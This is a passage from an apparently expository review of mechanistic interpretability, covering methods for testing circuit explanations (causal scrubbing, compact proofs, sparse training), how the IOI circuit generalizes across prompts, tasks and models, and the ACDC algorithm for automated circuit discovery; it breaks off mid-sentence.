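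In IOI, likewise, averages over ABC prompts preserve the information that the sentence calls for a name, so the circuit can omit the components that compute this. Including those components requires an ablation that removes the information. Researchers should write down the claim first, choose the ablation that matches it, and report the spread across prompts along with the mean. Percentages from different ablations are not comparable. This also affects benchmarks for automated localisation, which often score algorithms against circuits that people found by other methods.

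### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test the roles as well as the list. Researchers write their explanation as a small graph of steps, such as "find where the repeated name first occurred", and match each step to a part of the model. The explanation then permits two kinds of replacement:

1. If a part of the model computes only one property of the input, its activation is interchangeable with its activation on any other input that has the same property.
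2. If a part doesn't matter, its activation is interchangeable with its activation on any input at all.

In a single run, the algorithm works back from the output to the input, making as many random replacements of both kinds as the explanation allows. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

One of the IOI experiments amounts to a single step of this procedure. If the S-inhibition heads carried only the position of the repeated name, replacing their outputs with those from prompts with different names in the same positions should leave the logit difference unchanged. When Wang and colleagues made this swap, 69 per cent of the logit difference remained, so an explanation based only on position would be incomplete.

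Redwood Research tests the claim that a part of the model holds no relevant information about an input by replacing the part's activations with real ones from other inputs. Replacing them with zero or an average would also remove that information, but it would remove the part's normal variation too, which may affect later components. The final score is a percentage of the model's performance, where 100 per cent is the intact model's performance and zero is the performance with randomly shuffled labels.

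The team tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced and almost never makes a mistake. They proposed that two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, and that a third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. This explanation recovered 93 per cent of performance. The score fell to 88 per cent when they added an account of how the first two heads get their information, to 84 per cent when they instead added an account of the third head's inputs, and to 72 per cent when they included both. A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

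Despite the score of 72 per cent, the scrubbed model's loss, a penalty for putting low probability on the right answer, was 1.22. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, and a rule that ignores the string and always gives that probability has a lower loss, 0.57. The scrubbed model still classified 82 per cent of strings correctly, so the explanation does capture something. Its loss was high because it made its errors with high confidence.

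The explanation of the induction circuit did worse. The team tested the two-head account from the Dursley example on web text, at tokens where induction is likely to help. It recovered only 35 per cent of performance. They raised this to 86 per cent by letting the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, giving it more of the first layer's output, and treating three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens as a special case. The textbook explanation, though fair for a clean example, is a poor description of what the heads do in ordinary text.

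A low score is easier to interpret than a high one, because several kinds of wrong explanation can pass. When two properties nearly always occur together, the test gives little evidence of which one a head detects. The team at first described the two counting heads in the parentheses network as checking only that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match. That version scored 88 per cent, which did not reveal that the heads also check the first character. An explanation can also score too well if it omits components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name-movers.

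Whether the test catches a mistake also depends on how finely the explanation divides the computation into steps. One reply in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a model that sorts lists by merge sort and an explanation that says it uses quicksort. The swaps will break the model and expose the mistake if the explanation divides quicksort into steps, but not if it has a single step called "sort the list".

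Researchers have applied the method to several toy models, but its use has been limited. One of its authors later admitted being confused about what the percentages mean. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the team's scores, including mediocre ones on IOI, were lower, though still too high to dismiss. The same author proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. Wang and colleagues had already done this with prompts that repeat the right answer, and their success is still one of the more convincing pieces of evidence for their circuit.

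### Rebuilding the mechanism

A researcher who understands an algorithm should be able to write it, as Cammarata and colleagues did when they built an artificial version of InceptionV1's curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves in a different orientation. They first tested what the neurons respond to, using natural images and artificial curves of varying angle and radius. They then used the weights to work out how earlier neurons for lines and simpler curves combine into the detectors, and set the artificial network's weights by hand to match.

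Anything missing from the explanation is also missing from a hand-built network. Ablation alone couldn't have tested the account this way, because it keeps the trained weights, which may do things that nobody has noticed. However, two networks can give similar responses by different means, so the match shows only that the algorithm is sufficient, and the evidence that InceptionV1 uses it has to come from the analysis of the weights. The method also requires a behaviour simple enough for a person to program neuron by neuron, and nobody has done the same for the IOI circuit.

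Neel Nanda and colleagues came closer to a complete account in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113, and found that it uses trigonometry. The network represents each number $a$ by the values $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ for a handful of frequencies $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number. This places the numbers around a circle, so that counting past 112 leads back to 0. The attention heads and the MLP block then combine the two inputs by the identity

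$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a matching one for the sine. Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a logit close to a weighted sum of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over its frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum when $c$ is the right remainder. At a wrong answer, some of the waves may be high but others are low, so using several frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

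Redwood Research recounts that the main check on the explanation of the modular-addition network was to remove frequencies. Removing the ones in the explanation greatly increased the loss, while removing others at random had no effect. One commenter on *Causal Scrubbing* wrote a version of the causal scrubbing test for the same network and reports that the explanation held up quite well.

Few explanations of a trained network are as nearly complete as the one for modular addition, in large part because the task is easy to study. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can test the network on all of them, and mathematicians already had a theory of adding numbers on a circle. Researchers who study how models process English can't test every possible sentence and have no comparable theory to start from.

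### Compact proofs

Mean ablation gives the unexplained parts of a model typical values, and causal scrubbing gives them random ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave them the worst values they could possibly take. If the model still gets the right answer, the result is a theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\text{accuracy of } M \text{ on } x\big] \ge b$$

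for the whole input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, with no sampling. Each proof has two parts. One is a general mathematical argument that a certain program, given any weights of this type, computes a valid lower bound. The other is the record of running that program on the actual weights. The researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

The method scores an explanation by both the lower bound $b$ on the model's accuracy and the length of the proof, because a high bound or a short proof is trivial to achieve alone. A proof that accuracy is at least zero needs no work, and running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy without any understanding. An explanation is useful if it allows a short proof of a high bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical framework for the field, recommends the method because the bound measures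 accuracy and the length measures simplicity. It also notes that the explanation can come from any other technique.

Gross and colleagues applied it to transformers with one attention head and no MLP block, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 such models from different random starting points. In each model, the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. Three of their proofs show how the trade-off works:

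| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing, all 16.8 million inputs checked | $2^{47}$ | 99.9 per cent |
| Cubic | The split of the model into separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3 per cent |
| Sub-cubic | The full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2 per cent |

The cubic proof saves a factor of about four million because, in this architecture, a model that is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, must also be right on the mixed sequences made from them. The sub-cubic proof doesn't check all of the simpler sequences either. It uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so it can handle many small numbers together by assuming the worst case among them.

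The true accuracy is still 99.9 per cent, so the drop to 70 measures what the explanation doesn't account for. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to use more of the explanation, and the bound for a model was usually higher when the explanation fitted that model's weights more closely. Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying. They relate this to knowing that the head copies numbers but not how its matrices do so with fewer dimensions than there are numbers.

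Small approximation errors cause the most trouble. Treating the head's attention scores as a function of size alone is a very good approximation. But the scores are a product of several matrices, and approximating each matrix separately while assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives a bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless. In practice the errors mostly don't reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this, in which case no amount of interpretability would yield a short proof. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would lose the guarantee but may be the only version of the idea that can work on models with many layers. So far they have shown the proof method working on a toy task, without MLP blocks or layer normalisation, and the proofs taught them nothing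 qualitatively new about the models.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

A valid bound doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how many explanations of a single network would meet the field's usual criteria. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits.

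They used both of the usual research strategies, starting from circuits and starting from algorithms. For the first, they found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. For the second, they took two ways to build XOR out of simpler gates and searched for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. They counted a match as perfect only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

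When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

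The count of circuits is less alarming than it looks because it rests on accuracy, the weakest test in this section. A circuit can be perfectly accurate while leaving out a redundant part, and many such circuits would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention-based test, a kind that researchers usually regard as strong evidence. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

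Whether it matters that a network has more than one acceptable explanation depends on how the explanation will be used. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but predict the same results, and physicists use whichever is convenient. An engineer who wants to predict or adjust one behaviour can choose between two explanations of a network in the same way. Someone who argues that a model lacks a certain mechanism can't, because one acceptable explanation may include the mechanism and another may not. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are nothing like a language model, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem would disappear at larger scale needs to show why.

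### Small networks that resist explanation

Even a network with a few hundred parameters can be hard to understand fully. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment and funded the compact-proofs project, has collected examples in *AlgZoo* (2026), a set of recurrent networks and transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC knows of the work on parentheses and modular addition, but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the models in the set.

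A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. The network that picks the largest of four numbers has about 8,300 parameters, several times more than any network in *AlgZoo*, yet one sentence describes its algorithm. Modular addition needed an even larger network. In both cases, training happened to find a neat solution. When a small network instead relies on many overlapping approximations, it may have no short description, and a demanding standard of understanding will show this where an ablation score might not. ARC deliberately set a high standard to challenge researchers who hope to understand language models completely, so its results don't count against partial explanations that serve a narrower purpose.

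### Training models to have simpler circuits

Ordinary training may tangle a network's mechanisms, so Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried changing the training in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has few connections, so it can't easily take part in dozens of unrelated computations.

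The team chose simple tasks, such as closing a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. To extract the circuit for each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and attention channels (single dimensions of a head's vectors) that could still do it with everything else ablated. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predict code equally well. In the quotation mark circuit, one early neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. A person can often understand a circuit like this within a day.

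The circuits also pass a stricter ablation than the IOI circuit did. Gao and colleagues replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average over the whole training distribution, instead of over prompts built to resemble the task. Averages over all kinds of code contain very little task-specific information, so the circuit has to perform more of the task without help from the rest of the model. The test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing, which would also check the role of each part.

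Sparse transformers are new models, so a clear circuit in one doesn't explain GPT-2 or any model that people use. Barez and colleagues therefore classify weight-sparse training as interpretability by design, separately from methods for discovering circuits. Comparing its circuits with the IOI circuit, whose 26 heads have 64 channels each, makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because both the model and the task are different. Replacing ordinary models with sparse ones is also impractical because a sparse model needs roughly a hundred to a thousand times as much computation to reach the same ability.

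Gao and colleagues have made a first attempt to connect sparse models to dense ones. They train a sparse model together with small translators, called bridges, that convert its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. A change to an understood feature of the sparse model can then carry over to the dense one. If this worked reliably, it would answer much of the objection, at least for narrow tasks. Even within a sparse model, however, randomly chosen neurons and connections are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team isolated.

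## Reusing a finished case study on other prompts, tasks and models

It took five researchers to explain how one small model completes 15 sentence templates. That is a lot of work for a narrow result unless the explanation also holds for other sentences, tasks and models. Researchers have now checked all three. Within a single model, the same heads recur, although this is less significant than it first seemed. The heads differ between models, but their roles mostly stay the same.

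### Other prompts

Wang and colleagues had tried the whole model on prompts that repeat both names, which leave the rule of striking out repeated names with no answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on them too. Their "DoubleIO" prompts mention the right name twice, by adding a remark such as "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, and their "TripleIO" prompts add a third mention. These are the mean logit differences on 200 prompts of each type:

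| Prompts | Whole model | Published circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90 per cent |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129 per cent |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259 per cent |

The model does worse when the right name is repeated, but a logit difference of 2.12 still makes that name about eight times as probable as the wrong one. The circuit does almost as well as before, even though its supposed algorithm can't solve these prompts.

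Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, which is to ablate every path outside the circuit. In the published circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the duplicate-token and induction heads, so the ablation removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated. In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John", which steers the name-movers to the right answer. This artefact could not have appeared on the original prompts, because they repeat only one name.

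The team repeated the path patching on the new prompts to find out how the model actually handles them. The same heads mattered most, and they played the same roles. Adding 10 connections to the original 110, to include the second "Mary", gave a DoubleIO circuit that keeps between 75 and 80 per cent of the model's logit difference, and adding 20 did the same for TripleIO. All three circuits use the same 26 heads. Some of this overlap arose because the team built the new circuits by adding to the old one, but the path patching covered every head in the model and found no important new ones.

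The team couldn't fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John" even in the intact model, which helps. Previous-token head 2.2 favours whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is the right one. So the simple rule about repeated names no longer held after the prompt changed, even though the list of heads still applied.

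Even within the original task, the same head may do somewhat different things. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that Franco and others traced circuits for single IOI prompts and found that the circuits fall into families by template. A name-mover head can receive quite different signals in different families and still move names. This fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that each template uses a slightly different circuit.

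### Other tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested the IOI circuit on a task with no names. In their version of the Colored Objects task, the prompt describes, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 Small does badly at this, so they used GPT-2 Medium, where they first had to find the IOI circuit again. All the original classes of head were present, but the one negative name-mover behaved differently. It attended to the repeated name and lowered that name's logit, which helps the model, and it was the most important single head for the logit difference.

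GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three colours in the prompt, but picked the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its circuit for this task resembles the one for IOI. Heads that detect duplicates respond to the second "pencil", and mover heads at the end copy a colour. In between, "content gatherer" heads carry information about the object in question to the final position, which directs the movers towards a colour, whereas the inhibition heads in IOI direct them away from a name. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 per cent) belong to both. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover belong only to IOI, and three content gatherers belong only to Colored Objects.

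An intervention in this study provides better evidence than its well-known head count. The inhibition heads are also active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so don't help. Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the negative mover to attend equally to the two wrong colours. If the explanation of IOI applies here, the mover heads should then attend less to those colours. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the logits roughly tripled. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5 per cent.

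Researchers used a study of names in a small model to identify which heads to adjust for colours in a bigger one, and to correctly predict the effect. This is an impressive test of the explanation, but the adjustment can't be used to improve the model because someone has to know which colours are wrong.

They chose the second task because they expected it to need similar steps. They also point to a published circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a range of years with a later year and shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit, so circuits for different tasks don't always overlap.

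### Consistency and specificity

The 78 per cent figure is hard to judge without knowing how much two unrelated tasks share. Li and Subramani (2026) provide that comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which studies five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. Older studies had asked whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a task. Li and Subramani also ask whether the same parts recur from one example of a task to the next, and whether they matter more for that task than for others.

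For each task they took 1,000 examples and extracted a separate circuit for every one. They did this with two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to estimate what patching each part would do. An example's circuit $C_i$ is the top 10 per cent of parts by estimated effect. The task's circuit $S_P$ then consists of the parts that appear in at least a share $P$ of the $n$ example circuits, and consistency is the average fraction of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

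$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses, on 200 fresh examples, when the researchers ablate the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks, the specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

which compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the other five. They computed everything twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons. With $P$ at 50 per cent, the results were:

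| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6 per cent | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4 per cent | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 per cent | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5 per cent | 26.8 points |

Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and an example's circuit contains 24 of these components. A reuse of 88.6 per cent would mean that about 21 of the 24 belong to the task's circuit. The model has 239,616 neurons, and a neuron-level circuit for one example contains about 24,000 of them. At 3.9 per cent reuse, fewer than 1,000 of those would belong to the task's circuit. That is still far more than chance, because if each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically none would appear in half of the examples.

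If ablating a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 50 points, a gap of 0.7 means that ablating another task's circuit lowers it by 49.3 points on average. A researcher who ablates the heads and blocks in a task's circuit and sees the task fail has therefore learned very little about that task in particular. The usual check, ablating a random set of the same size, doesn't detect this problem. By that check, the component-level circuits mattered for every task except Boolean logic.

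MLP blocks account for much of the component-level result. In the two Gemma models, 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP blocks. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no heads, which shows little more than that addition needs the MLPs. A circuit like that will recur in every example and overlap with any other task's circuit, and it leaves too few blocks for a properly matched random set. RelP's circuits in the Gemma models include many more heads, and there the gap was about 13 points. In the other three models it was roughly zero, so the average of 5.4 points is not close to the gap in any of the five.

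The neuron-level results also differed between tasks, which the averages do not show. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent of accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating other tasks' neurons removed only 26 to 31 per cent of accuracy on these four tasks. IOI and Boolean logic showed no gap between the two kinds of ablation.

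On IOI, the model gets every example right, and ablating the neurons that recur across examples changes nothing. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which behaved much like neurons throughout. Ablating the 256 features that recur across IOI examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, whereas ablating each example's own top features made the right name at least 100,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that the features which select the name differ from example to example. If so, the model may follow the same procedure each time despite the low reuse, but run it through different neurons for Mary and for Lisa. A circuit built from what the examples have in common would then leave those neurons out.

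The main results also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks that take several steps. The circuits also depend heavily on the method used to find them. EAP-IG's component-level circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average, but EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task overlap by only 0.23. Overlap here is the number of parts the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one.

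### A shared algorithm, or parts that any task needs

Merullo and colleagues' overlap of 25 heads out of 32 is 0.78 on the same measure. That looks less remarkable next to the 0.56 for tasks as different as addition and science questions, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Merullo and colleagues counted only heads. They interpret the overlap as a sign that their two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani object that a component may also appear in two circuits because every task needs it.

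Li and Subramani found that the six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of the heads is an attention sink, which puts nearly eight times as much attention on the start-of-text marker as on the prompt. The other two attend to the relevant words whatever the task. Li and Subramani did not analyse the MLP blocks, but suggest that they store knowledge or convert tokens into a form that later layers can use. They also acknowledge that reusing parts may be why models generalise well, in which case the shared components deserve study in their own right.

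A few experiments could decide between these readings, though more counting won't. One is to ablate the shared parts and also test an unrelated task, such as addition. If performance drops on IOI and Colored Objects but not on addition, the parts belong to something those two tasks have in common. Another experiment is to redirect a shared part instead of removing it, and predict the result from its role in the first task. Removing a general-purpose part would damage both tasks, but being general-purpose wouldn't explain why pointing the inhibition heads alone at wrong colours raises accuracy by more than 30 points. So the inhibition and mover heads probably form a mechanism that both tasks can use. The case for the other shared heads is weaker, because it rests mostly on their attention patterns and on how much patching them matters.

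Some components are also specific to one task. Li and Subramani compared the circuits for pairs of tasks and separated the components found in both from those found in only one. For most tasks, ablating the unshared components did no more damage to their own task than to the others. But ablating addition's unshared components removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition, against 25 per cent on the other tasks.

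Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and take different circuits for different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues gave a copying task to five models from Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then other words, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". The words came from four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture. For each model and set of words, Makou and colleagues ran the pruning algorithm ACDC three times on fresh samples, producing 75 circuits in all.

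Circuits for rare and common words differed, but so did circuits from repeated runs on the same frequency band. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections recurred in all three runs, yet circuits from different runs performed equally well on each other's test data. The difference between rare and common words therefore did not by itself show a separate mechanism for rare words. In every model except the smallest, swapping activations between bands made the output follow the prompt the activations came from at least 94 per cent of the time. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found two mechanisms in those models.

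Their work also bears on how to count reuse. Many studies, including Merullo and colleagues', compare whole heads. Keeping a head in a circuit usually means keeping all its outgoing connections, including ones that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model tested, keeping these extra connections raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five sets of words by 85 percentage points. Two circuits can therefore share many heads but differ greatly in their connections, and a shared core that seems sufficient may depend on connections that the search rejected.

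### Wordings and formats

Two papers from late 2026 test whether a circuit found in one format can be used to learn about another. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models of up to 32 billion parameters the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87 per cent in digits, 36 in English, 18 in Spanish and 7 in Italian. For each format they took the top 1 per cent of MLP neurons as the circuit. The overlap with the digit circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, so the three languages ranked the same by overlap as by accuracy. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.005.

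The relation also holds for single sums. A model that hardly uses its digit circuit on a sum written in words almost always gets the answer wrong, but a model that does use it may still get the answer wrong. The method therefore predicts failure better than success, and it can be used without the correct answers. In the one model where de Varda and colleagues compared the two, a much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about the next token, predicted correctness about as well in English and better in Spanish and Italian. They also say they can't tell what the shared neurons compute, so knowing the circuit's location was somewhat useful even without an explanation of what it does.

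In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested whether attention heads found with artificial prompts also matter in ordinary language. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C in varying proportions and looked for the heads that make its preference between "yes" and "no" depend on the counts. Without reselecting the heads, they then tested them on an English task in which the model reads 16 short reports (for example, that an item is open or not closed) and answers whether more of them support one state than the other. The model gets 77 per cent of these right. Ablating eight heads chosen only on the symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for eight heads chosen on the English task.

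About half of the effect carried over, which is a decent amount for prompts that contain no English evidence. But both tasks end in "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues concede that the shared heads may only help write the answer. Strong reuse was also rare. When they kept a set of heads fixed and changed the two answer words, only 6 per cent of 1,024 combinations met their thresholds both for removing the effect by ablation and for reproducing it by patching.

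### Other models and stages of training

Developers often keep training a model after someone has studied it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used saved checkpoints of Pythia models to study how further training affects circuits. They tracked the circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

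Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens in most of the models, regardless of size. Catherine Olsson and others had reported a similar result in 2022, with a range of 2 to 5 billion. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or along with the ability to do IOI. Induction heads have probably generalized better than any other case-study finding, appearing in models from a two-layer toy to GPT-2, Pythia and larger ones.

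Individual heads are less dependable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training, while other heads took over its function. A monitor attached to that head would have been useless from then on.

To test whether the algorithm stayed the same through such changes, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M and divided it into three steps much like those in GPT-2 small, from detecting the repeated name to setting the output. For each step, they ablated the expected heads and measured the change in logit difference as a share of the change from ablating everything that could have influenced the same target. The scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They stayed steady through the rest of training, even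 as heads swapped roles, and were also high in the larger models.

One exception is that the circuit in Pythia-160M doesn't use duplicate-token heads, though the circuits in larger models do. Another is that copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the correct name in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they mostly lower the logit of the wrong name, which helps the model answer correctly. Circuits also tend to have more components in larger models. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn, and warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. All their models share an architecture and a training set, so the agreement between sizes is weaker evidence that a circuit will appear in unrelated models. The same limit applies to the finding that GPT-2 Medium has the IOI circuit, because it belongs to the same family as GPT-2 small.

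This means an old explanation is a good first guess about a new model. Researchers can use it to decide what kinds of head to look for and in what order, which is most of the thinking. They still have to find the heads and check their connections again, but software can do much of that.

### Methods, names and answer keys

A case study's methods can be reused even if its findings don't generalize. Merullo et al., Nainani et al. and Tigges et al. all used path patching, which Wang et al. had introduced for IOI. Merullo et al. also kept the original decision to let the MLPs recompute, so their analysis had the same blind spot.

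The names of head types have spread just as widely, partly because they come with tests. Tigges and colleagues could follow heads through hundreds of checkpoints because earlier studies had supplied scores for how much a head behaves like an induction head, a successor head (which moves from "Thursday" to "Friday") or a name-mover. Makou and colleagues used similar scores to show that the connections common to all their word frequencies contain the known copying mechanism. In Pythia-1B, every head that scored as an induction head was in that common core. But a negative name-mover hurts the right answer in GPT-2 small and helps it in GPT-2 Medium, so anyone who reuses the label still has to check which effect the head has.

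Later studies have reused the IOI prompts. Tigges and colleagues generated theirs with the original team's code, and Li and Subramani took theirs from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which supplies standard tasks with matching contrast prompts. Researchers also use the finished circuit to test automated tools, since a good tool should recover most of the heads that people found by hand. Makou and colleagues had no such circuit for their copying task, so they had to decide how much to prune using only the size and faithfulness of the results.

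A circuit found by hand is an imperfect answer key. The IOI circuit is incomplete, so a tool will lose marks for finding a component the original team missed. Makou and colleagues' circuits share few connections and work equally well, so a tool may also lose marks for finding a valid alternative. An AI agent may score well because it has read the paper. Known circuits are therefore more useful for identifying tools that find nothing sensible than for ranking several good ones. For finer comparisons, researchers can use small transformers compiled from a program, where the correct circuit is known with certainty, but these are much simpler than any model trained on text.

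## Locating circuits automatically

Makou and colleagues could compare 75 circuits for one copying task because software traced all of them. A person still has to supply prompts that show the behaviour, contrasting prompts that don't, and a score (usually called a metric). The software then runs the patching sweeps that Wang and colleagues supervised for IOI and selects which connections to keep, but it does not identify what any component does.

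### Pruning one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching stage of a circuit study with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompts and save every activation.
2. Go to the node nearest the output and pick one connection into it.
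3. Replace whatever flows along that connection with its saved value, leave all earlier removals in place, and measure how far the output probabilities now are from the intact model's.
4. If the distance grew by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the connection for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. When every connection into the node has had its turn, move one node back and repeat, skipping nodes that no longer lead to the output.

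With $M$ for the model, $C$ for the graph so far, $e$ for the connection and $D$ for the KL divergence, ACDC removes $e$ if

$$D(M \,\|\, C \setminus e) - D(M \,\|\, C) < \tau$$

ACDC runs each test on a graph it has already partly pruned, so the order of the tests matters. If either of two heads can do a job alone, ACDC drops the one it tests first and keeps the other, so the circuit is faithful but incomplete. On an induction task, Conmy and colleagues found that changing the order in which they visited a layer's heads made the results better or worse.

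The IOI test used 50 examples of a single template, with ABC prompts as the contrast. One run took eight minutes on a single GPU and kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Another test used the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. At the threshold used, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 belong to the circuit that researchers had already published, which has 262 connections in the ACDC team's version, so ACDC added no false connections but missed most of the circuit.

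### From 32,000 passes to three

The number of connections is what makes exact testing slow. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer $\ell$ (counting from zero) can receive input from the token embeddings and from the 13 components of each earlier layer, which makes $1 + 13\ell$ possible senders. Researchers count its query, key and value inputs separately, so the 12 heads of a layer have 36 inputs between them. The MLP block also receives input from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives input from everything. The total is

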